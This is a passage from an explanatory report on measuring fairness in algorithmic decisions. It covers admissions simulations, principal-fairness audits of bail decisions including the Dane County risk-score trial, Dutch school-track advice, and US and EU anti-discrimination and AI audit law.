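The committee sees only race and the test score. With λ = 1/4, admitting someone from the target group counts as an extra quarter of a graduate. For each of the five definitions, the researchers calculated the most useful rule that satisfied the definition and compared it with the efficient rules. In every case, some efficient rule produced more graduates and admitted more people from the target group.

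The gap was largest for counterfactual and path-specific fairness, where the best rule was a lottery that admitted half of all applicants. The equations imply that this lottery would produce about 31,000 graduates and admit about 16,700 people from the target group. Admitting the highest-scoring half of each group would admit about as many people from the target group and produce roughly 38,000 graduates.

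Corbett-Davies and colleagues repeated the simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They mapped all the rules that satisfied each definition, not just the most useful one, and found that none was efficient.

Unlike designers of real systems, the designers of this simulation knew the equations. To impose principal fairness, a college would need to know how applicants' two potential outcomes pair up, which it cannot learn from data alone. Path-specific fairness requires a causal graph, which can vary with the method used to infer it. Zanna and colleagues applied three such methods to the same income data and found that a path relevant to fairness could be present, absent or unresolved.

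### Whose preferences the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that committee members rank the applicants within each group in the same order. A member who cares about rural applicants or family hardship may use a different order and object to a swap that everyone else prefers.

Committee members who care only about degrees may still disagree about whom to admit. The committee's utility counts the admitted students who graduate, but a member might instead count the degrees that admission adds. In the simulation, an applicant with a preparation of 3 has a 95% chance of graduating if admitted and 92% if rejected, so admission adds 3 percentage points. For an applicant with a preparation of 0, it adds 12. The theorem applies if all members rank applicants by the same one of these measures, but not if they use different ones.

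Corbett-Davies and colleagues widened the class of preferences to include any way of combining academic strength and diversity, provided that more of each is always preferred. However, the general theorem treats the value of an applicant with given characteristics as fixed while the population varies. In the admissions example, this value includes the applicant's chance of graduating, which depends on the population. For this setting, they prove the result for counterfactual equalized odds when the chances of graduating follow beta distributions, and describe the general case as an open problem.

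None of these preferences gives any weight to fair procedure. In the example with 900 places, the second rule admits 53% of the people in group A who would graduate if admitted, but 44% of those in group B. The rule that closes this gap admits the same 400 people from group B and replaces 72 people in group A who would graduate with 72 who would not. A person might think closing the gap is worth losing 72 graduates, but doing it this way is a weak form of fairness to group B.

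Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that someone might favor a procedure on principle, or because it builds trust and so leads to better outcomes later. But they find the ethical case for many mathematical definitions of fairness unclear, and they would put a preference for diversity into the utility function instead of imposing a constraint. Some colleges may be unable to do this, because efficient rules often use a different cut-off for each racial group, and in 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

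### Approximate fairness

A designer could allow small gaps between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their critique still applies to such rules, but their theorems concern exact equality. In the example, a tolerance of one percentage point would permit an efficient rule if the best chance in group B were 99%. With a best chance of 50%, the tolerance would have to be about 9 points, because no pair of cut-offs that fills the 900 places makes both gaps smaller. Whether an approximate constraint avoids the problem therefore depends on how much the groups differ.

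If efficient decision rules almost never satisfy a fairness definition exactly, a violation is weak evidence of bad design. An auditor learns more from how far a rule departs from the definition and why.

### Statistical parity

The main theorem does not apply to statistical parity because parity and the number of places impose only two conditions, which two cut-offs can meet. In the example, the rule that admits 450 people from each group satisfies parity and is efficient.

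Parity faces a similar problem when places are unlimited and everyone agrees on what is best. The most useful rule then applies the same risk cut-off to everyone, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this rule almost never satisfies parity. In their example, screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would then miss a useful test, and white Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would have a needless one.

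Statistical parity can also reduce the number of places for a disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used synthetic data, modelled on the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black hospital patients, to compare ways of filling about 1,000 places in a care programme. One way was to choose the patients with the highest predicted risk of high medical costs, a rough sign of serious illness. This enrolled 758 patients who went on to have high costs, and 205 of all those enrolled were Black. Under statistical parity, the programme enrolled 747 high-cost patients and 113 Black patients. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so parity required a higher cut-off for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, and parity increased their enrolment.

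Medical cost was a poor measure of need. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions. A programme meant for the sickest patients would therefore enrol too few Black patients if it ranked people by cost, even without a parity constraint.

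## Auditing real decisions with experiments and incomplete records

To test principal fairness, an auditor needs the detention rate within each stratum, but nobody can see which stratum a person belongs to. Imai and Jiang show how to calculate these rates from a court's records under two assumptions, unconfoundedness and monotonicity. As before, D = 1 means detention and Y = 1 means a new crime.

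### From the records to rates within strata

The auditor first estimates two crime rates for each group: m₀, the rate if the court released everyone in the group, and m₁, the rate if it detained everyone. As in the earlier example with arrest records, the auditor estimates m₀ by averaging the crime rates of released people over the covariates of the whole group. The detained people give m₁ in the same way. The detention rates within the strata are then:

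- **Safe:** 1 − Pr(D = 0, Y = 0 | A) / (1 − m₀)
- **Preventable:** (m₀ − Pr(Y = 1 | A)) / (m₀ − m₁)
- **Dangerous:** Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | A) / m₁

Under monotonicity, everyone who is released and commits no crime is safe. Dividing their number by the total number of safe people therefore gives the share of safe people the court released, and the court detained the rest. For preventable arrestees, the formula divides the number of crimes the court prevented by the number it could have prevented. Only dangerous arrestees commit a crime in detention, so the last formula divides the number of people who did so by the total number of dangerous arrestees.

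Imai and Jiang's two-group example shows what happens when monotonicity is false. The court in that example is fair, but 60 of the 500 arrestees in group A and 40 of the 500 in group B are backlash cases. Suppose that the auditor somehow knows m₀ and m₁ exactly:

| Share of the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New crime if the court released everyone (m₀) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| New crime if the court detained everyone (m₁) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
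| New crime in the records | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Released, no new crime | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Detained, new crime | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The formulas then give these detention rates:

| Stratum | Group A | Group B | True rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − 0.30/0.42 = 28.6% | 1 − 0.36/0.48 = 25.0% | 20% |
| Preventable | 0.08/0.16 = 50% | 0.12/0.24 = 50% | 50% |
| Dangerous | 0.30/0.42 = 71.4% | 0.20/0.28 = 71.4% | 80% |

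The auditor would wrongly report discrimination among safe arrestees because the formula counts backlash arrestees as safe. The court detains half of the backlash arrestees, which raises the apparent detention rate for safe people in both groups. The rate rises more in group A, where backlash arrestees make up 60 of the 210 people who would commit no crime if released, compared with 40 of 240 in group B.

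The other two rows match across the groups only because of the numbers in the example. The rate for preventable arrestees is correct because the court happens to detain backlash arrestees at the same rate, 50%. If it detained only 20% of backlash arrestees in each group, the court would still be fair, but the formula would give 72.5% for preventable arrestees in group A and 60% in group B.

The auditor would see no sign of the problem in these figures, because crime is lower under detention than under release in both groups and so no stratum has a negative size. A small number of backlash cases could produce the false result. If group B had none, 30 in group A (6% of the group), half of them detained, would be enough to explain the whole gap among safe arrestees.

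An auditor has to estimate m₀ and m₁ rather than read them from the records. In group A, 40% of released people and 60% of detained people commit a new crime, because the court tends to detain dangerous arrestees. Using those figures as m₀ and m₁ would make the preventable share −20%, which is impossible, so the auditor would at least know that an assumption had failed.

Imai and Jiang also give a method for auditing a decision rule even before anyone uses it, provided the auditor knows the rule's inputs. The auditor weights each person by their estimated chance of belonging to a stratum. Suppose a rule releases 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being safe, and detains 100 who each have a 20% chance. About 100 of the 200 people are safe and the rule detains about 20 of them, so the estimated detention rate among safe people is 20%. These estimates also depend on monotonicity.

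### Outcomes that the records leave out

Selective labels make m₀ hard to estimate, because a court does not learn what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 arrestees in group A and 80 of 100 in group B, and a fifth of those released in each group commit a new crime. As part of testing counterfactual equalized odds, an auditor wants to compare detention rates among people who would commit no new crime if released.

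Unconfoundedness means that detained people, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. But a judge may have detained someone because of a threat made in the courtroom, which the records omit. The threat is an unobserved confounder, a factor that is related to both the decision and the outcome but missing from the data. Such factors can make detained people riskier than released people with the same records.

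The auditor can recalculate the detention rates for different assumptions about the detained people:

| Share of detained people who would commit a crime if released | Detained in group A, among people who would commit no crime | Detained in group B, among people who would commit no crime |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as among released people | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 40% | 24 of 72 (33%) | 12 of 76 (16%) |
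| 60% | 16 of 64 (25%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| 70% | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

With no assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 45% in group A and from 0% to 24% in group B, so the auditor cannot tell from the records alone which group the judge treated more harshly. A sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Here the gap disappears if 70% of the people detained from group A and 20% of those detained from group B would have committed a crime. The auditor must then decide whether the judge could have had such good private information about one group and none about the other.

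*Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops general bounds on how well an algorithm predicts when there may be unobserved confounders. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this approach covers measures such as calibration and mean squared error, as well as rates of wrong decisions.

Another approach uses differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter judge would have detained, and the behaviour of those people after release supplies some of the missing outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method for pretrial release in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, for people whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about what those judges might have seen.

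### The Dane County trial

An experiment can avoid some of these problems even when nobody is willing to randomise detention. In Imai and colleagues' Dane County trial, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases.

The printout gave separate scores for the risks of failing to appear in court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It also recommended a type of bail. The scores do not use race or sex. The judge could choose a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or cash bail.

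The published analysis covers 1,891 arrestees from the first year of a 30-month trial, each followed for 12 months. The judge saw the printout in 948 cases and not in the other 943. In each group, 705 arrestees received a signature bond, so the printout made almost no difference to the overall use of cash bail. It also had no clear average effect on the three outcomes, although violent crime showed some signs of an increase among women.

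Even a null average effect could hide changes within strata, such as more cash bail for preventable arrestees and less for safe ones. Because there were three levels of bail, the researchers defined the strata by the mildest decision that would prevent the bad outcome. For failure to appear, they estimated that:

- 67% of arrestees were safe and would appear after a signature bond.
- 6% were easily preventable and would appear only if bail was set, even if it was $1,000 or less.
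- 7% were preventable and would appear only if bail was above $1,000.
- 20% were risky and would fail to appear whatever the judge decided.

For new violent crime, more than 90% were safe.

Randomising the printout does not by itself identify these shares, because the judge still chose the bail. It does identify the direction of some effects if monotonicity holds and the printout affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. For example, with two levels of bail, if showing the printout increased crime, the judge must have become more lenient towards preventable arrestees, because only their behaviour depends on the decision. The researchers assumed unconfoundedness to estimate the size of an effect.

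### Fairness with and without the score

To measure unfairness in a stratum, Imai and colleagues take the largest gap between groups in the probability of a decision at least as severe as d:

Δᵣ(z) = max |Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a, R = r) − Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a′, R = r)|,

where z is 1 if the judge sees the printout and 0 otherwise, R is the stratum, and the maximum runs over all groups and all levels of bail. In Dane County, the largest gap was always in the use of cash bail of any amount. If 28% of safe men and 16% of safe women received cash bail, for example, Δ would be 12 percentage points for the safe stratum. The printout makes decisions less fair in a stratum if Δᵣ(1) is larger than Δᵣ(0).

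Without the printout, the judge already seemed more likely to impose cash bail on men than on women in the same stratum. The printout appeared to widen this gap. The increase was statistically significant for violent crime in every stratum except the safe one. Among men, the printout had no statistically significant effect on the gap between white and non-white arrestees. There were too few women to compare them by race.

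The trial's raw counts, which ignore the strata, point the same way:

| Arrestees who received cash bail | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26%) | 210 of 744 (28%) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |

The gap between men and women grew from 5 to 12 points. But a simple 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −2 to +15 points, so these counts alone are consistent with no change. The result for violent crime also warrants caution because the data contain only 109 violent crimes, few of which involved women.

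The estimates also suggest how the gap might have widened. With the printout, the judge seemed more lenient towards women in every stratum, so the printout may not have helped the judge tell which women were risky. For violent crime, the judge seemed harsher towards men in every stratum except the safe one. The researchers caution that factors related to sex, rather than sex itself, could explain these differences.

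Unconfoundedness means that ρ, the correlation between the unrecorded influences on the judge's decision and on the arrestee's risk, is zero. This is doubtful here, for the reasons given earlier, so the researchers repeated their main analysis of the judge's decisions with other values of ρ. The estimated effects were similar when ρ was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3, although those for women became much less certain at higher values. This analysis still assumes monotonicity, so it would not reveal the kind of error in the two-group example.

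The strata also help to judge the recommendations. The estimates for failure to appear imply that cash bail would be unnecessary for about five people for every one whose absence it prevented. The researchers found that a signature bond was the best choice in most cases unless a missed hearing or new crime was considered much worse than unnecessary bail. The printout's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions.

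### Judge, score and language model

In a later study of the same trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume neither monotonicity nor unconfoundedness of the judge's decision. They consider only Y(0), what an arrestee would do if given a signature bond. The judge errs by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime (a false negative), or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one if given a signature bond (a false positive).

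Selective labels hide false positives, but the trial identifies how the printout changes their number. Randomisation makes the share of people who would commit no crime after a signature bond the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. These people either received a signature bond, and appear in the records as having committed no crime, or received cash bail and were false positives. Any difference between the halves in the share of the first group therefore implies an equal and opposite difference in the share of false positives.

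The counts of new crimes that Imai and colleagues published illustrate the calculation:

| | Without the printout | With the printout | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.67 |

False negatives fell by 1.07 points. Since the second row grew by 0.67 points, false positives must have fallen by 0.67, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. A simple 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues used an updated version of the data and adjusted for covariates, and they too found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes. They describe the update as slight, but the share of arrestees who failed to appear is 18% in their data and 29% in the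 earlier version, so the definition or recording of that outcome may have changed.

The researchers also asked what would happen if the court followed the printout's recommendation automatically. The trial didn't test this, so the data give only bounds. Without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the recommendation was cash bail, and required cash bail in 89 cases where the recommendation was a signature bond. The trial recorded what happened after a signature bond for the 195 people, but not for the 89.

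The bounds can still be informative. In the earlier data, only 36 of the 705 people who received a signature bond without the printout committed a new violent crime. Even if all 36 were among the 195, following the recommendation would have imposed needless cash bail on the other 159. Following it could have spared at most 89 people from needless bail, so false positives would have risen by at least 70 overall. It would have avoided at most 36 false negatives, so total errors would have risen by at least 34, or 3.6% of cases.

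The full analysis also found that the score alone produced substantially more false positives than the judge, and significantly more errors overall for violent crime. The gap in false positives was especially large for non-white arrestees, so an algorithm that does not use race could still have burdened them more than the judge did. Differences in false negatives were mostly not significant.

Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how one weighs false positives against false negatives. For failure to appear, the data support preferring the judge if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and in no case did the data support preferring the score.

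The researchers then gave Llama 3, a language model, the facts the assessment uses and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. Llama 3 also imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, for all three outcomes and in every subgroup, and made more errors overall. It dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so this result is poor evidence of how they would perform. The model also had less information than the judge.

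Like counterfactual equalized odds, this definition of an error ignores whether the stricter decision would prevent the crime. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that considering both potential outcomes would require stronger assumptions.

### How the trial compares with other evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review research on three questions: how well risk scores predict, whether they predict better than judges, and whether they change what judges do. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the next. In one review they cite, six pretrial tools had AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who offends than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

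Comparisons of algorithms with judges give mixed results. Simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that following a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. Their model was more complex than the Public Safety Assessment, so their result does not contradict the Dane County findings. Rambachan (2024) used the same data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where such mistakes occur improved results, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on policy preferences.

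On the third question, a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools were associated with small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Dane County trial, which they consider reasonably large. They conclude from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial makes a very large effect of this tool unlikely, but the interval for new crime calculated above is consistent with an improvement of several percentage points. The trial also covers only one tool in one county.

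The review reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 76% of cases with the printout and 70% without it. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed only a few decisions, which may be the simplest explanation for the null result.

### Test scores and school tracks

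*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* covers Dutch primary schools where teachers recommend a secondary-school track before students take a national test. If a student's score reaches a cut-off, the teacher must consider recommending a higher track but may refuse.

The researchers compared about 27,700 students who either just reached the cut-off or missed it by one point. They treated the one-point difference as random among students with the same initial recommendation, after adjusting for how strict each school's recommendations tend to be. Here D = 1 means the teacher raises the recommendation, and Y = 1 means the student graduates from a higher track than initially recommended, which is good for the student.

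Monotonicity here means that a higher recommendation never stops anyone from finishing a higher track, which is the opposite direction from the bail example. This leaves three strata: helpable students, who finish a higher track only if the teacher recommends it, and always-high and always-low students, who finish in the same track regardless of the recommendation.

Reaching the cut-off raised the share of students who finished a higher track by 4.4 percentage points (standard error 0.45). Only helpable students can account for this increase. Their share of the population is unknown, but it is at most 68%, so the teacher must have raised the recommendation for at least 4.4/68, or 6.5%, of them because of the cut-off. The other estimates follow similar reasoning:

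| Stratum | Share whose recommendation rose because of the cut-off | Effect on these students |
|---|---|---|
| Helpable | 6.5% to 100% | They finish a higher track |
| Always high | 5.6% to 5.7% | They avoid a later change of track |
| Always low | 7.3% to 90% | They start a track that is too hard |

The researchers judge the policy beneficial overall because helpable students gain for life, while the main harm to always-low students is having to change track. Across all tracks combined, the data did not show that the policy caused a net loss, even when misplacing an always-low student counted as much as wrongly keeping a student in a lower track.

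These bounds assume that reaching the cut-off matters only through the teacher's recommendation. But reaching it might also give students confidence, or encourage parents to push for a change later. The researchers estimated this direct effect under another assumption and found it could be large. For one track in one year it was 10 percentage points, more than the 7.7-point total effect they had estimated for that track over both years. However, allowing for direct effects hardly changed the lower bounds in the table.

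To test fairness, the researchers compared how often teachers raised recommendations for immigrant and other students in the same stratum. They made the same comparison between students from poorer and richer families. They found that access to test scores raised the chances of immigrant and poorer students relative to the others, and concluded that this access made recommendations fairer.

The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. Students below the cut-off are not normally eligible for a higher recommendation, so their rates are close to zero in every group whether or not the initial recommendations were fair. Above the cut-off, principal fairness requires equal rates, so a higher rate for immigrant students departs from it. The higher rate makes the whole process fairer only if teachers initially placed immigrant students too low. The researchers believe they did, but this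 test cannot show it.

The fairness estimates also require unconfoundedness. This assumption could fail if a teacher considers a student's behaviour in class, which the data do not record. If the students whose behaviour impresses the teacher are also more likely to finish a higher track, the estimated rates within strata will be wrong, and the error may differ between immigrant and other students.

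## What laws and official audits measure

Few organisations have to run anything like the Dane County trial. Discrimination law relies mostly on the rates at which an employer or lender selects people from each group, and requires causal evidence only at certain points.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, allows two kinds of discrimination claim. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains, disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice falls more harshly on one group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent.

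### Disparate treatment and the effect of race

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, cites a Supreme Court case in which "because of" indicates but-for causation. In this sense, an employer rejects someone because of race if it would not have rejected the same person had their race been different. This definition concerns the effect of the protected attribute on the decision.

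A court considers how the employer treated the application, not how race affected the applicant's schooling, so counterfactual fairness is a poor match for the legal question. Greiner and Rubin's effect of perceived race is a closer match.

Even that match fails when an employer has two reasons for a rejection. Since 1991, a claimant has also been able to prove a violation by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. Suppose a manager rejects a black applicant partly because of race and partly because the applicant lacks a licence the job requires. The manager would also have rejected a white applicant without the licence, so race did not change the decision. The employer may still have broken the law, but the claimant cannot get damages if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision without considering race.

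### Disparate impact and the search for an alternative

A disparate-impact claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

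The first step resembles a test of statistical parity, but unequal rates alone do not prove a case. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, because the claimants had to identify the practice responsible. The causal question is how the employer's selection rates would change without the practice, not how the employer would treat the same applicant if their race were different.

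The second step is a dispute about which characteristics justify a difference. This step doesn't require principal fairness. A test can predict job performance and still pass 80% of the men who would do the job well but only 60% of the women who would.

At the third step, claimants need to know how well an alternative would work, which is difficult when outcomes are missing for rejected people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that the available data are sometimes enough to determine this without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. The method applies when accuracy is measured as the share of correct classifications and fairness as statistical parity.

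For example, suppose each of two groups contains 100 loan applicants of type 1 and 100 of type 2. In each group, a bank has lent to 80 applicants of each type, and 60 of the type 1 borrowers repaid but only 20 of the type 2 borrowers did. A new algorithm approves all of type 2 and refuses all of type 1. Approving type 1 and refusing type 2 instead would classify at least 40 more of each group's 200 applicants correctly, even if every type 1 applicant the bank hadn't lent to would have defaulted and every such type 2 applicant would have repaid. Approval rates would stay at 50% in both groups. If the bank had lent to only a few people of each type, the missing outcomes could reverse the result.

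### The impact ratio

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the same ratio. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, with groups defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations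 of the two.

Suppose a tool decides which applicants get an interview:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Selected for interview | 120 | 63 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The women's ratio, 21/30 or 0.70, fails the four-fifths rule. It does not violate Local Law 144, which sets no minimum.

If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 220 men and 130 women score above it, the rates are 55% and 43%, and the ratio is 0.79. The two ratios differ because the employer interviews only the highest scorers, and women make up a smaller share of that group than of the top half.

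The ratio can also make a large difference in rejection rates look small. If a tool selects 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, although the tool rejects women five times as often. An employer can also raise the ratio without helping anyone. In the example above, interviewing 15 fewer men would lower the men's rate to 26.25% and raise the women's ratio to 0.80.

None of these figures shows whether rejection left anyone worse off. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant has a job six months later, which is good for the applicant, and let the default action be an interview. Two towns could have the same 400 men, 300 women and selection rates as in the table, but different numbers of people harmed:

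| Applicants who would have a job only if interviewed, but whom the tool rejected | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 28 (7% of men) | 120 (40% of women) |
| Second town | 140 (35% of men) | 24 (8% of women) |

In the second town, perhaps most of the rejected women soon find other jobs. The tool harms a larger share of men than of women there, yet the women's impact ratio is 0.70 in both towns.

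Enforcement of Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied largely on complaints, but had received only two in about two years. A rejected applicant who doesn't know that an employer used an automated tool is unlikely to complain.

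### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, HR Dive reports. The Justice Department then removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, including state and local agencies and schools, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Labor Department made a similar change, and the EEOC decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

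The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The office would allow liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Differences in group rates would then serve mainly as indirect evidence of disparate treatment. The opinion also presumes that common requirements are job-related, including the high-school graduation requirement that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*.

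Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders dispute this reading. They argue that Supreme Court decisions allow both parts of Title VII to operate together, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. Courts do not have to follow the opinion. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability remains under Title VII and state and local laws.

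The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. A proposed rule from the EEOC (2026) would end the reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race, sex and type of job. These reports do not contain selection rates, but without them regulators would have less information about where to look for disparities.

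### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops both requirements. The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services, but it does not list bail. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

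The law applies only if a system's output affects the outcome of a decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. This condition concerns the causal effect of the software on the decision, not the effect of race. Organisations must tell people that they use such a system. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct inaccurate data and offer human review where commercially reasonable. They do not have to calculate group rates. People can still bring discrimination claims under existing state law, and courts must divide fault between the system's developer and the organisation that used it.

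The EU AI Act treats many systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for these systems begin to apply on December 2, 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on August 2, 2028.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not prescribe a fairness measure. Public bodies and some private users, including lenders that use AI to score individual borrowers, will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must identify who could be harmed and how, but do not have to estimate how many people would do better under another decision.

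An auditor usually needs data on protected attributes to find bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets providers and users process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The provision does not let them pass the data to other parties, so an outside auditor may have to ask the company to run the analysis. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which could prevent a later check on how people fared.

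| Law | Group rates | Causal evidence | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate impact | Usually needed to prove a claim | Must show that the practice caused the disparity | Not required |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Required every year | Not required | Not required beyond the bias audit |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | No specific rate required | Not required | Required for some users |

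### What an auditor would need to test for harm

Complying with any of these laws could still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a decision harmed people. That would require:

- **A stated alternative decision.** The organisation must say whether it compares the system with human review, approval of everyone or no service at all.
- **Logs of recommendations and final decisions.** Without both, an auditor cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the person who used it. The logs should also show which version produced each recommendation and whether the decision-maker saw it.
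- **Outcomes for refused people.** Repayment records show what happened to a bank's borrowers, but not whether refused applicants lost a job or found a cheaper loan elsewhere.
- **Randomised or near-random variation.** Some similar people must receive different decisions for reasons unrelated to how they would fare.

Existing laws provide only part of the evidence an auditor needs to identify causal harm or discrimination. Colorado requires organisations to keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the law. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but does not require anyone to follow up the people refused. Human review under Colorado's law would produce a second decision about the same person, which could help an auditor, but people who ask for a review may differ from those who don't.

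Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, then picks 1,000 of them by lottery and approves their loans. Y = 1 means an applicant is financially stable a year later. If 60% of the lottery winners are stable, compared with 50% of the other 9,000, refusal lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 13. If approval is the default action and we ignore sampling error, the bounds given earlier imply that refusal harms between 10% and 50% of these applicants.

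### The limits of randomising decisions

The lottery gives loans to some people who the lender expects will struggle to repay them. It is still easier to defend than refusing qualified people at random, because it adds an option that applicants can turn down. A judge could not defend detaining someone by coin toss, because the law requires a reason specific to that person.

Medical researchers usually justify a randomised trial by pointing to uncertainty about which treatment is better. That justification is weaker if evidence already favours one decision, or if a mistake would be hard to reverse. Informed consent helps, but people who need a loan or want to leave jail may not feel free to refuse.

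US rules for federally funded research generally require consent, which an ethics board can waive only if the risk is minimal. They give extra protection to prisoners, including people detained before trial. The EU AI Act lets providers test many high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, but generally requires informed consent and the ability to reverse the system's decisions, which is easier for a loan refusal than for a month in jail.

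Some designs avoid randomising the decision itself. The Dane County trial instead randomised whether the judge saw a score. A college with too few places can hold a lottery among applicants with almost equal scores, and a public agency can introduce a system office by office in random order. The results may not apply more widely. For example, a lottery near the cut-off provides little evidence about applicants far below it.

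### How strongly to state a causal claim

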